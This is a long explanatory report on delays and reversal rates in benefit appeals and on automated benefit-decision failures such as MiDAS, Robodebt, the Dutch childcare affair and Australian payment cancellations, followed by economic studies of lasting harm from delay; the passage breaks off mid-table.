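From fiscal 2014 to 2019, about 48,000 of the roughly 3.64 million people who appealed (1.3%) filed for bankruptcy while waiting for a decision. The agency eventually approved benefits for 44.6% of these 48,000, or about 21,000 people.

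GAO did not try to determine whether the appeal had contributed to these bankruptcies either. Another 45,000 applicants had filed for bankruptcy before they claimed benefits, and 90,000 filed after their final decision. Illness and lost earnings can bankrupt people at any of these points. The later filings may include people who built up debts during the wait, but they may equally include people who lost their appeal and had no income afterwards.

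There is good reason to suspect that waiting plays some part, because applicants can't earn much without losing their claim. In 2020, most applicants who earned more than $1,260 a month were disqualified. So they can't take whatever work they can find during a long gap between payments, as most people would.

Bankruptcy is also a narrow measure of hardship, because it misses people who have no debts but are sleeping on a relative's sofa. People with a bachelor's degree made up 7.5% of those who appealed but 13.1% of those who went bankrupt while waiting, probably because they had more debts to discharge, more property to protect and more money for a lawyer.

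### Faster hearings and slower first reviews

Hearings have become much quicker since then. The Social Security Administration's *Annual Performance Report FYs 2025–2027* gives the average number of days at each stage.

| Stage | Fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First decision on a claim | 218 | 231 | 226 |
| Reconsideration | 213 | 231 | 241 |
| Hearing | 450 | 342 | 284 |

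The agency describes its hearing waits as "historic lows", but waits for reconsideration have grown. They average 241 days, about twice the median that GAO found for 2008 to 2019. A few very long cases usually raise an average above the median, but they are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

The averages for the three stages add up to 751 days in 2025, compared with 881 in 2023. The total is only a rough guide to one person's wait, because the averages come from different people. It also leaves out the time to file, which can be 60 days at each stage, and the time to carry out a favourable ruling. The agency counts a judge's award as on time if its payment centre processes it within 60 days.

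More recent figures suggest that hearings may slow again. According to the Social Security Administration's *Caseload Analysis Report* (2026), hearing decisions took an average of 275 days in July 2026, a little less than in fiscal 2025. But the number of people waiting had risen 30% in ten months, from 278,526 to 362,272, while the number of judges on duty had fallen from 990 to 922.

The average time for finished cases can stay low for a while as a queue grows, since it covers only people who have reached the front. Little's law can show the growth earlier because it estimates the wait by dividing the number of pending cases by the rate of decisions. In July, the judges and a few attorneys decided 1,756 cases per working day, a rate at which the queue would take 206 working days, or about 300 calendar days, to clear. By the same method, the wait at the start of the fiscal year was about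 285 days, so the increase was modest. July was also the first month of the year in which the office decided more cases than it received.

The office held the increase down by deciding more cases with fewer judges. In October 2025, it decided 1,432 cases per working day. The Social Security Administration wants to raise the number of hearing cases per staff year further, from 83 in fiscal 2025 to 121 in 2027, which would leave about 31% less staff time for each case. It plans to automate some of the preparation and develop AI systems that help draft rulings. Unless these changes save enough time, the agency will be shortening the wait by having judges examine each case less carefully than before.

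### One set of decisions, several reversal rates

Faster rulings are only useful if reviewers correct wrongful decisions, and the obvious measure of this is the share of decisions they reverse. In *Mathews*, the two sides gave the U.S. Supreme Court reversal rates for disability decisions ranging from 3.3% to 58.6%, all calculated correctly.

The highest figure was the share of appealed reconsideration decisions that judges reversed. The Court preferred to count reversals as a share of all decisions against recipients, appealed or not, which gave 12.2%. About three-quarters of those reversals came at reconsideration, which took a median of two months at the time. Excluding them, because those recipients had waited less, lowered the rate to 3.3%.

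The 12.2% that the Court called an overall rate of error counts every decision that nobody appealed as correct. Chilicky's case would have counted as correct because he did not appeal, yet the agency awarded him benefits when he applied again.

A reversal doesn't always reveal an error. Recipients could send new evidence at any stage, and doctors carried out fresh examinations in 30% to 40% of appealed cases in fiscal 1973. An official may be right to refuse a claim on thin evidence, and a judge may also be right to grant it a year later after seeing a full set of scans. Some people become more ill while they wait. Others get older, which can be enough to change the decision because the rules take age into account, and the agency may approve an applicant in her fifties when it would refuse a similar one aged 49.

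By the Social Security Administration's own measure, state offices made the right initial decision in 97.8% of disability cases in fiscal 2025, yet 49% of the concluded appeals that GAO studied ended in an award. The figures cover different years, but a change in accuracy could hardly explain the whole gap. The agency's measure covers all initial decisions, including approvals, while the appeals came from people who thought their refusal was wrong and often had new evidence. The same office can therefore have both a low error rate and a high reversal rate.

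### Refusals of care in Medicare Advantage

The gap is even wider in Medicare Advantage, the private insurance plans that cover more than half of Americans on Medicare. These plans often require prior authorisation, meaning the insurer must agree to a treatment before it will pay. This reverses the burden of a hold, because the patient goes without care until the insurer agrees.

Since January 2026, insurers have had seven days to decide an ordinary request, down from fourteen, and 72 hours to decide an urgent one. A patient who is refused has 65 days to appeal. The insurer then has 30 days to reconsider an ordinary refusal of care and 72 hours to reconsider an urgent one. If it still refuses, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. The insurer's two decisions on an ordinary request can therefore take 37 days, even if the patient appeals immediately. This means another month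 of pain for a patient waiting for a knee replacement. Only the urgent route is likely to be quick enough for a fast-growing tumour, so the outcome depends on someone requesting it.

KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that insurers fully or partly refused about 3.2 million requests in 2023, or 6.4% of the total. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the refusals, and insurers fully or partly overturned 81.7% of those they reconsidered.

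Out of every 100 refusals, about 12 were appealed and just under 10 were reversed. The reversal rate of about four in five therefore applies only to appealed refusals, and nobody reviewed the other 88. If every reversal corrected an error, the appeal figures alone can't narrow the error rate for all refusals beyond a range of about 10%, if the other 88 were all right, to about 98%, if they were all wrong.

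The inspector general of the US health department had doctors and coding experts examine a random sample of refusals that 15 large insurers issued during one week in June 2019. The inspector general reported in 2022 that 13% of the refused prior authorisation requests met Medicare's coverage rules and should have been approved. The sample is small and old, but it is much better evidence of the error rate than appeals are, and it puts the rate near the bottom of the range that the appeal records allow. Doctors presumably appeal the refusals they expect to win, often by sending a document that was missing the first time.

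Even this low rate leaves many patients without care. Insurers issue millions of refusals a year, so 13% is several hundred thousand, and most refusals never reach a reviewer. As in the simple model of delay, getting more people to contest wrongful refusals would probably help more than shortening the 30-day period.

#### Refusals that involve an algorithm

The best-known dispute about automated refusals concerns nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. Families of UnitedHealth customers sued the company in 2023, alleging that it used these estimates to cut off payment for nursing-home care against doctors' advice. UnitedHealth replied that the tool helps staff and families plan care but does not make coverage decisions, and that those decisions follow Medicare's criteria.

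The lawsuit alleged that the program had a 90% error rate, based on the share of refusals overturned on appeal. The families themselves say that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, so the figure describes a very small group of contested cases and doesn't measure the program's overall error rate. The figure for Medicare Advantage as a whole has the same weakness, but to a lesser degree.

In 2024, a US Senate subcommittee reported that UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the company was automating more of its process. The timing suggests that automation may have contributed, but it doesn't show that software made the additional refusals or that they were wrong.

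The review window in these cases is short. A nursing-home patient gets at least two days' notice that payment will end and must request a fast independent review by noon on the day before payment ends. A patient who stays during the review and loses may have to pay for the extra days. Some will go home instead, and if they fall there, winning the appeal won't undo the fall.

### Who pays when payments continue

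Suspension prevents this hardship, but its cost depends on who uses it. According to the figures in *Mathews*, judges reversed 58.6% of the cases they heard, which came to 3.3% of all decisions against recipients. If both figures describe the same group, about 5.6 of every 100 people with a decision against them went to a hearing, of whom 3.3 won and 2.3 lost. Continuing payments only for those who went to a hearing would have meant paying seven people who went on to lose for every ten who won.

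But the U.S. Supreme Court expected far more people to appeal once they had nothing to lose by it. If all 100 had appealed and only the same 3.3 deserved to win, the agency would have kept paying 29 people who lost for every one who won. Under Posner's formula for injunctions, a wrongful cut would then have to do 29 times as much irreparable harm as delaying a correct one to justify suspending cuts during appeals, compared with only 0.7 times as much in the first case. The majority also warned that the money might come "out of the pockets of the deserving", since a benefit programme has a limited budget.

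Agencies discourage weak appeals by asking people who lose to repay the benefits they received during the appeal, which protects the budget but shifts the risk to the appellant. Suppose an agency decides that a disabled worker who receives $1,500 a month has recovered, and he asks in time for payments to continue. At the average waits for fiscal 2025, reconsideration and a hearing would take 525 days, or just over 17 months. If he loses, he could owe about $26,000. If he declines the payments and wins, he gets about the same amount as back pay, but only after going 17 months without the payments.

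Taking the payments makes sense for someone who is sure of winning and may be unavoidable for someone with no other income. The choice is hardest for people with an honest but uncertain case, who have ten days to make it. The agency can waive the debt if the person appealed in good faith and repayment would cause hardship or be unfair, but nobody can count on a waiver in advance. The debt can also be wrong. Automated debt systems made this error on a large scale, and governments later had to abandon them.

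In food assistance, losing an appeal does less harm because states collect the debt slowly. Suppose a state wants to cut a household's monthly benefit from $300 to $180, and the household keeps the full amount for the two months the appeal takes. If the household loses, it owes $240. For an honest mistake, the state can generally withhold no more than 10% of the benefit or $10 a month, whichever is greater. Here the limit is $18 a month, so repayment takes a little over 13 months. That is unpleasant but unlikely to make anyone lose their home.

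The two debts differ partly because of the size of the benefit and partly because of the wait. The disability agency has reason to expect more such appeals, because it plans to complete 600,000 full medical reviews of existing recipients in fiscal 2026, up from about 401,000 in 2025. If it could decide both stages of an appeal in 120 days, the worker's largest possible debt would fall from about $26,000 to about $6,000, and the agency would have far less to recover from people who can't pay.

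## Inquiries into automated benefit decisions that were later reversed

A successful appeal corrects one person's case, but the system that made the error can keep making it. This happened for years in Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands, where automated systems helped officials wrongly accuse or bill many thousands of benefit recipients. All of them had some right to object, and some won, but the systems kept running until auditors, courts or parliaments intervened.

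Most of the software was far simpler than modern AI. It matched records and applied fixed rules, although the Dutch tax office also used a model trained on past cases to select applications to check.

### Michigan's unemployment fraud findings

From late 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to look for fraud. When information about a claim conflicted, MiDAS opened a case, established the overpayment and any fraud penalty, and sent out a questionnaire, according to the agency's later reply to auditors (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2023). The state designed the system to run without human oversight, according to Bridge Michigan.

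Claimants who sued the agency said that many questionnaires went to online accounts they no longer had reason to check, because their benefits had ended long before. Anyone who didn't answer within ten days could receive a fraud finding by default. Claimants then had 30 days to appeal, but anyone who had missed the questionnaire could easily miss the finding too. The penalty could be up to four times the overpayment, so an alleged overpayment of $1,000 could become a debt of $5,000 before interest. Some people learned of the accusation only when the state took their tax refund or part of their wages.

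Michigan later rechecked MiDAS's fraud findings, including those that nobody had appealed. MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, and 93% of the findings checked in a first, partial review were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). A second review covered about 28,000 cases. By May 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had reversed 47.5% of those it had examined that year, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

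The two rates describe different groups of cases. The state seems to have first reviewed findings that the computer had made alone, while staff had taken some part in many of the others. If the first review covered every case that the second did not, and each rate held for all the cases in its review, the state wrongly found fraud in about 37,000 cases, or 69%. This rough estimate is close to the 40,000 people Bridge Michigan counts as wrongly flagged. Some of them may still have been overpaid because of an honest mistake, since a reversal cleared them only of fraud.

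The agency finished its review in August 2017, nearly four years after the first findings.

### Robodebt and income averaging

Robodebt was the popular name for an Australian scheme to recover benefit overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. It ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*.

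Recipients had to report their income every fortnight while they were on benefits, but the tax office had only a total for the year. In many cases the scheme divided the yearly total evenly across the fortnights. It then based the debt on the difference between this average and the income the person had reported, as ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* explains.

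Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year and claims no benefits. She then loses her job and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight for the other half, during which she earns nothing. Under a simplified income test, she can earn A$100 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and loses 50 cents for each dollar above that. She was entitled to every payment she received, but averaging gives a different answer:

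- average income: A$26,000 ÷ 26 fortnights = A$1,000 a fortnight
- apparent overpayment: (A$1,000 − A$100) × 0.50 = A$450 a fortnight
- apparent debt: A$450 × 13 fortnights on benefits = A$5,850

She received A$6,500 in benefits, so the government would be asking for 90% of it back. The tax office would have the same total for a second woman who worked all year for A$1,000 a fortnight and hid it while claiming, but she really would owe the A$5,850. A reviewer with only the yearly figure can't tell the two women apart, however carefully they check it.

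Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission into the scheme, says he warned about income averaging in 2017. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, he points out that the method assumes people earn steadily all year. That assumption is wrong for people without standard full-time work, and for students, whose academic year doesn't match the tax year.

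The first letter typically asked people to go online within 21 days to confirm or correct their income for the year. The woman in the example could truthfully confirm an income of A$26,000 and still receive the false debt. To disprove it, she would need payslips, possibly five or six years old, showing when she had earned the money. Some people had moved and never saw the letter.

Australians could ask for a review of a Robodebt debt at any time and then go to a tribunal, so a short appeal period was not the problem. Tribunal members struck down income averaging in numerous cases while the scheme carried on, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The tribunal didn't publish its rulings at this first level, so other recipients couldn't cite them. The department could accept the loss of one debt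 instead of appealing to a higher level, where a defeat would have been public.

The Robodebt scheme was facing heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept raising debts from income averaging alone until November 2019, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). If it had raised debts at a steady pace, about two-thirds would have come after 2016. The true share is probably higher, because the scheme began as a small pilot.

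The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that income averaging, as the department used it, was inaccurate and unlawful. Some of the people billed may have been overpaid, but the averaged figure couldn't prove it, so nobody can say exactly what share of the debts were wrong.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax office pays parents an allowance towards childcare. Its software scored applications for risk, and officials investigated those with high scores. Dual nationality was one criterion for identifying possible fraudsters, according to NL Times' *Officials in childcare benefits scandal investigated for lying to Parliament committee* (2022).

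Officials then decided what to do with the families the software had selected. *Dutch gov't severely criticized in parliamentary hearings on benefits scandal* (NL Times, 2023) quotes one speaker as saying, "They were not automated decisions." This fairly corrects accounts that blame an algorithm for everything. The selection still mattered, because some families faced a harsh rule that others with the same paperwork did not.

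Under that rule, parents who couldn't document part of their childcare costs could lose the whole allowance. If a family received €12,000 and couldn't prove that it had paid its own share of €400, the tax office could demand all €12,000 back. It wanted the money in a single payment, and some families owed tens of thousands of euros for several years of childcare. The Associated Press quotes the parliamentary inquiry's finding that "an administrative error without malicious intent" could set off a fraud investigation.

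Dutch law allows six weeks for an objection and then an appeal to a court, although DutchNews.nl (2023) reports that parents had no opportunity to appeal or apply for debt relief. Until 2019, the highest administrative court accepted the tax office's all-or-nothing reading of the law. A faster hearing would have helped parents little, because they could object on time, reach an independent judge and still lose under the same rule.

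The parliamentary inquiry held judges responsible, along with ministers, civil servants and parliament (DutchNews.nl, 2020). Its report, *Unprecedented injustice* (Dutch House of Representatives, 2020), led to the cabinet's resignation in January 2021. By then the tax office had labelled at least 10,000 people fraudsters (DutchNews.nl, 2021).

The National Ombudsman had been publishing warnings about harsh fraud policy since 2010, and he told a later inquiry that taking them seriously would have prevented a lot of suffering. Parents had six weeks to file an objection, but the warnings took about a decade to have any effect.

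### An Australian cancellation nobody decided on

Australia's benefit system failed again while the Royal Commission was investigating Robodebt. Job seekers must attend appointments, apply for jobs and complete other tasks to keep their benefits. Those who repeatedly fail to do so enter a "Penalty Zone", where a third failure without a reasonable excuse led to cancellation. People whose benefits were cancelled lost four weeks of payments and had to apply again.

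In April 2022, Parliament changed "must" to "may" in this rule. Officials had been required to reduce or cancel the payment if there was no reasonable excuse. Now they also had to decide whether cancellation was appropriate in the person's circumstances. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), nobody changed the software, which still cancelled the payment as soon as an official recorded that there was no reasonable excuse.

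The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) had drafted the change to support existing practice, and told the benefits agency that no processes would change. DEWR's policy team assumed that its lawyers knew about the automation, while the lawyers assumed that the policy team understood what the new wording required.

By July 2024 the system had unlawfully cancelled 985 payments to 964 people. An official had reviewed each case but considered only the first of the two questions. A person can therefore review a case without anyone making the decision to cancel.

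An appeal was unlikely to uncover that the official had skipped a step the law required, because nothing in the letter revealed it. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's second report, *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the letter gave no detailed reasons and mentioned the right to a review in small print at the end. Someone who read that far would naturally have argued about the excuse.

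Outside lawyers who were advising DEWR on another matter noticed the problem in September 2023. DEWR received draft legal advice in March 2024 but did not stop the cancellations until July, almost ten months after the first warning. The Ombudsman wrote that DEWR appeared to have passed the risk to job seekers. DEWR began contacting the people affected in June 2025. By then, someone who lost a payment on the day the new law took effect would have waited 1,154 days.

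A separate software error shortened a review window by two days. People whose payments had stopped had 28 days to get back in touch with employment services before the system cancelled their benefits. The program counted those days from the notice of their original failure instead of the later notice telling them to get in touch.

Cancellations for missing this 28-day deadline resumed on 26 October 2026, after a pause of about two years. Most of the other powers to reduce or cancel payments remain on hold until human decision-makers are in place. Duggan expects them to be in place in early 2027 (*Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*).

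The number of people affected may be far higher than 964, because the Ombudsman counted only cancellations made under one of the available legal powers. The government cancelled more than 80,000 payments in the year before the pause under the rules that have now returned, according to The Antipoverty Centre (2026) in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*. Economic Justice Australia, a campaigning network of legal centres, estimates from its own analysis that the government illegally cancelled the payments of roughly 310,000 people, but no inquiry has confirmed this figure.

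### Why the right to object did so little

More time to appeal would have helped some people in Michigan, where 30 days could pass before a claimant learned of the accusation. It would have done little in the other cases, because Robodebt had no strict deadline, Dutch judges applied the same rule as the tax office, and the Australian job seekers couldn't see the error.

The agencies also had much more time than the people they accused. Robodebt pursued debts going back five years or more, then gave people 21 days to respond. Over those years, employers close and people throw away payslips, but the agency's records survive. The longer the agency waits to accuse someone, the stronger its case looks. If the agency had to prove the debt, the delay would weaken its case instead.

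Placing the burden on recipients also favours those who are good at explaining themselves. Before a job seeker enters the Penalty Zone, officials check whether the tasks set by an outside employment company are realistic. In 51% of 3,820 checks over three months in 2024, they concluded that the person couldn't meet the requirements. In 60% of those cases, the main reason was something the person had only just disclosed. The Ombudsman noted that some people can't speak up for themselves, or don't know what the company has recorded about them. Someone who didn't mention an illness, for example, could have gone on to lose income.

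In all these systems, officials could take or withhold money before anyone had properly heard the recipient's side. Australian job seekers with few failures on record get five business days to give a reason before their payments stop. In the Penalty Zone, where a mistake does the most harm, payments stop at once. From April 2022 to July 2024, officials investigated 18,170 reported failures by people in that zone and overturned 27% of them, about 4,900, after talking to the people involved. Payments had probably already stopped in those cases. The Ombudsman recommended giving everyone the five days, which would turn the check into a pre-execution hold.

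Even a successful appeal may correct only the appellant's own decision. Suppose a faulty rule produces 100 wrongful decisions a week and the first successful appeal takes 40 weeks. If the agency then fixes the rule, it has 4,000 decisions to correct. If it corrects only the appellant's file and uses the rule for four years in total, it makes 20,800 wrongful decisions. If one in a hundred of the people affected appeals and wins, the agency corrects 208 of them.

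Robodebt followed the second course. An agency can avoid that course by recording why reviewers reverse its decisions and pausing the rule when the same reason keeps coming up. DEWR had figures showing how often officials overturned the employment companies' decisions, but the Ombudsman could not tell how DEWR used them.

### Refunds, compensation and what neither could reach

| Case | Restored | Compensated | Beyond repair |
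|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS | More than $20.8 million in refunds | A $20 million class action settlement in 2022 | Bankruptcies, in unknown numbers |
| Robodebt | About A$751 million refunded and the remaining debts cancelled | A$112 million in 2022 and a further A$475 million approved in 2026 | Deaths by suicide after debt notices |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Repayment demands withdrawn | At least €30,000 for each family | Years that children spent in care |
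| Australian cancellations | A$872,964 repaid to 604 people by December 2025 | Further claims, with invitations from October 2026 | Weeks without money for food or rent |

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports the refunds in Michigan. They returned money that the state had collected, but they came too late to help claimants pay their rent in 2014. Claimants who went bankrupt between those years may also have had other debts, and the state didn't try in either review to establish how many bankruptcies the fraud findings caused.

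Mothers told the Royal Commission about sons and daughters who had died by suicide after receiving a Robodebt notice. Their testimony establishes that the deaths followed the notices and describes the distress the notices caused, but it can't show how many people would otherwise be alive. The Commission was firmer about the distress. In a passage quoted by Albanese, the *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* concluded that "people were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money".

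Dutch news reports often use stronger causal language than the evidence supports. NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"* (2024) states that hundreds of children were removed from their homes "as a result" of the affair. Debt can push a struggling family into crisis, but courts place children in care for many reasons, and some of these families may have had other serious problems. Only a comparison with similar families whom the tax office left alone could separate the effect of the affair from the effect of those problems. Whatever the cause, a child can't get back years spent apart from their parents. DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) reports that one couple, Jurgen and Gerda Deceuninck, were still fighting for their children's return in 2024.

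The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) required people to register for Robodebt compensation by 6 March 2026 or lose any claim to it. The notices went out in November 2025 by post, email, text message or online inbox, so people had about four months to register. Someone who had missed the original debt letter because they had moved house could miss this notice for the same reason.

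About 125,000 people registered and will share the A$475 million, an average of A$3,800 each, according to SBS. The Federal Court approved the settlement on 23 June 2026, almost eleven years after the scheme began. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that the government introduced a bill in September to exempt the compensation from tax and from income tests that could have reduced recipients' benefits. Parliament passed the bill that month.

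Governments also had to decide how much proof to demand from victims, and DEWR demanded a lot. It paid only job seekers who it believed would have kept their benefits if an official had considered the second question. People who had borrowed money or paid late fees had to make a separate claim. The Ombudsman called this unfair because it required people to reconstruct their circumstances three years after the agencies' error. The 604 people repaid by December 2025 received an average of A$1,445, roughly the four weeks of benefits they had lost.

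The Dutch government instead promised a flat sum, so that families wouldn't have to prove each loss. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported, from seven sources and internal documents, that at least 20,000 people who received compensation were not victims (NL Times, *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say*, 2026). At €30,000 each, that would come to at least €600 million. Even with the flat sum, many parents were still waiting for effective compensation in 2024. Both governments would have spent less by examining the cases properly before taking the money, when the records were recent and most families had lost little.

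SBS reported in 2023 that the Robodebt Royal Commissioner, Catherine Holmes, thought an individual compensation scheme would be too complex and proposed higher welfare payments instead. Higher payments would help people on benefits now, but not someone who paid a false debt in 2017 and has since found work.

### The errors that never led to an inquiry

Governments set up inquiries into major failures. If an agency wrongly bills 50 people, notices within a week and cancels the debts, no royal commission will study it. The cases that inquiries cover can show how a review window fails, but not how often, and counting only them would make every automated benefit system look like a failure.

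The Ombudsman listed every known fault in the Australian system, including a few less dramatic errors. DEWR found one in April 2020 that kept people in the Penalty Zone too long, and didn't fix it until 2023. It found another during routine checks in February 2024 and fixed it in April, by which time the system had wrongly applied 99 penalties to 73 people.

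## Studies of lasting damage from temporary decisions and delays

A count of people who died or went bankrupt while waiting for a ruling, such as GAO's, doesn't show how many of them the wait harmed. People who wait longest differ from people who get a quick answer, which alone can make waiting look more or less harmful than it is. Economists therefore look for natural experiments, where luck or an arbitrary rule decided who waited longer or carried a bad mark for longer. Several such studies found effects on work, crime and deaths that lasted after the delay ended, although a large American study of credit marks found almost no effect on jobs.

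Most of the decisions in these studies were lawful, and few if any involved AI. The studies therefore measure the effects of slow or adverse decisions on people, which may differ from the effects of wrong decisions.

### Luck in place of an experiment

Raw records can understate the harm of waiting. In the US disability system, examiners tend to approve the sickest applicants fastest because their conditions plainly meet the medical criteria. Few of these applicants would have worked again, however long they waited. The records therefore show low employment after these short waits, which hides some of the damage that long waits do to healthier applicants.

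Records can also overstate the harm. *Eviction and Poverty in American Cities* (Collinson, Humphries and colleagues, 2024) found that the circumstances of tenants in Chicago and New York were already getting worse before their cases reached housing court. Anyone who compared evicted tenants with their neighbours would therefore count earlier troubles as effects of the eviction. Even so, the paper found that an eviction order increases homelessness and hospital visits and lowers earnings for the first two years. After that, tenants have more debt and worse credit scores.

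Random assignment deals with both problems. If an office assigns files at random, the applicants who get a slow official are on average as old, as ill and as well qualified as those who get a fast one, so any later difference in employment between the two groups must come from the official. A rule that depends on a cut-off birth date can also deal with them, because people born a few weeks apart on either side of the date differ little except in which rule applies to them.

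The results apply most directly to delays about as long as the ones luck produced. If luck added a few weeks to some waits, the study provides weaker evidence about the effects of a three-year wait.

### Slow disability decisions

In *Does Delay Cause Decay?*, Autor, Maestas and colleagues (2017) followed 1,009,382 people whose applications for US disability benefits received a first decision in 2005. Within each office, chance largely determined which examiner got which file, after allowing for a few factors such as the type of impairment. Examiners took about three months on average, but some were much slower than others. Slow examiners were no stricter than fast ones, so their applicants waited longer for the same answer.

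The clearest results concern the 361,169 people whom examiners approved at the first decision. If an applicant's examiner was a month slower on average, the applicant waited about 0.6 months longer. (The figure is below 1 because an examiner's average partly reflects the cases that happened to land on the desk.) Three years later, such applicants were 0.23 percentage points less likely to earn at least $1,000 a year. The effect of a full month of waiting is therefore

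0.23 ÷ 0.6 = about 0.39 percentage points

That is a 4% fall, because only 9.7% of these people were earning that much. A simple comparison of long and short waits gives 0.20 points, about half the true effect. Each month of waiting also cut annual earnings by $126, or 8.6%. Six years after the decision, the loss in employment was still 0.33 points, but the effect on earnings was no longer statistically significant.

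Many applicants stayed out of work while they waited, because they could lose their claim if they earned too much. Autor and colleagues suspect that the applicants' skills decayed. The applicants may also have got used to not working, or employers may have distrusted the gap in their work history.

One check supports the idea that time out of work caused the damage. New recipients may try out a job without losing benefits, but only from five months after the disability began, so a delay that ends within those five months doesn't keep anyone out of work longer than the rules already do. A slower examiner made no detectable difference for people approved that early, but each extra month led to a loss of 0.46 points for the rest.

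These people won benefits at the first attempt, and the agency paid up to 17 months of back benefits. They lost little money through the delay, but the delay still affected their chances of working six years later. In *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the U.S. Supreme Court had treated late payment as a harm that back pay could largely repair. Autor and colleagues' result is evidence against that view for new applicants. It is weaker evidence in cases like Eldridge's, because he had been out of work for years when the agency stopped his benefits and so had less employment to lose.

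For all applicants, including those refused at first, each month of delay lowered employment by 0.31 points after three years. The average applicant waited 13.5 months for a final decision, which implies a total loss of 4.2 points. After six years, the implied loss had shrunk to 1.6 points. These totals are less certain than the monthly figure because they rely on every month of delay having the same effect.

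The study doesn't directly measure wrongful refusals. People approved without an appeal received a favourable decision late. Those who won on appeal, after an average of about 28 months, come closest to having a wrong decision reversed, but some won because of new evidence or worsening health.

### Credit marks in Sweden and the United States

A change in Swedish practice shows the effect of keeping a missed-payment mark in a credit file a few months longer. Until October 2003, Swedish registries deleted these marks on 31 December of the third year. That month, as part of a computer upgrade, they began deleting each mark exactly three years after recording it. Someone who defaulted in February 2000 carried the mark for three years and eight months, while someone who defaulted in February 2001 carried it for three years. People who defaulted in November of either year carried it for three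 years.

In *The Labor Market Effects of Credit Market Information*, Bos, Breza and Liberman (2016) compared early-year and late-year defaulters in both years, which removes general differences between years and between seasons. Their sample was 15,232 people who had taken out pawn loans and gone at least 20 months without another default.

The change shortened the mark's life by 5.5 months on average. In the year the mark disappeared, people who lost it sooner were 2.8 points more likely to have worked all year, compared with a usual rate of 43%. They also earned about $480 more, or roughly $1,050 for each year of the mark. The effect on earnings was about four times the effect on borrowing. In the 2018 version of the study, Bos and colleagues put the loss of employment at 3 points for each extra year of the mark, a smaller effect per month than the earlier figures imply.

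By the following year, the original mark had gone from everyone's file, so any remaining gap was damage that deletion had not repaired. The gap in full-year work had shrunk and was no longer statistically significant, but people whose marks had disappeared sooner were still about 3 percentage points more likely to have earned any wages. Having the mark for a few extra months therefore affected work for at least a year after it was gone.

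Employers seem to have caused most of the effect. Lenders could see how many debts a person had failed to pay, but employers saw only a flag showing that there was at least one. When the flag disappeared, employment rose as much for people with few unpaid debts as for people with many, although only the second group could borrow more. Spouses' incomes might have risen if easier credit had helped the whole household find work, but they didn't change.

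All of these marks recorded real defaults, but an employer who sees only a flag can't tell whether it is accurate, so a false flag would probably do similar damage to someone with similar prospects.

The American study, *Bad Credit, No Problem?* (Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2019), found a very different result for jobs. It used the fact that US credit bureaus remove a bankruptcy flag after seven years if the debtor followed a repayment plan, and after ten years if the debtor gave up assets instead. At year seven, only the repayment group loses the flag. The study covered about 300,000 credit files and the tax records of 3.5 million people.

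Three years after the flag disappeared, credit card limits were $1,328 higher, compared with an average of $2,784 before. Employment barely changed, and the results rule out a gain of more than 0.4 percentage points in employment or 0.4% in earnings.

Dobbie and colleagues offer a good explanation for the small effect on jobs, which is that employers learn little from an old bankruptcy. They looked at people whose bankruptcy flags had recently disappeared and were no longer visible to lenders and employers. These people were 11.1 percentage points more likely than others with similar credit scores to fall behind on a mortgage (the rate for people who had never gone bankrupt was 11.7%). But they were about as likely as anyone else to stay in a job.

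They attribute the contrast with Sweden to how rare debt trouble is there. In surveys from around 2008, 0.7% of Swedish households were behind on a loan other than a mortgage, while about 21% of American households were late on debt payments. The surveys asked somewhat different questions, but a bad mark clearly stands out more in Sweden.

The Swedish marks were also newer, at three years old compared with seven for the American ones. Dobbie and colleagues warn that their results are less informative about newer marks, which employers may take more seriously. A false entry disputed in its first year is newer than either kind, so the American study gives little reassurance to someone who has just lost a job offer because of one.

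Credit scores rose by 9 points in the quarter the flag was removed, but card limits rose steadily over three years to reach the $1,328 gain. The comparison group still had its flag, so the study doesn't show whether people ever caught up with those who had never been flagged. *Credit Market Consequences of Credit Flag Removals* (Dobbie, Keys and Mahoney, 2017), an earlier study of 246,000 people, also found that scores, card limits and balances rose after bureaus removed flags for bankruptcies and written-off debts.

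### Benefits lost at 18

Supplemental Security Income (SSI) is a US benefit for poor families with disabled children and for poor disabled adults. A 1996 law required officials to review children's eligibility at 18 under the stricter adult criteria. The review applied to recipients who turned 18 after 22 August 1996, while nearly everyone who turned 18 before then moved onto the adult benefit without one.

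Deshpande and Mueller-Smith (2022), in *Does Welfare Prevent Crime?*, compared 28,843 young people with birthdays within ten months of that date, using available criminal court and correctional records. At the cut-off, the share who lost the benefit at 18 rose by 36 percentage points and charges rose by 0.17 per person. If the review affected only the people it removed, each removal led, on average, to nearly half a charge more over the next two decades.

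| Outcome from age 18 to 38 | Without removal | With removal |
|---|---|---|
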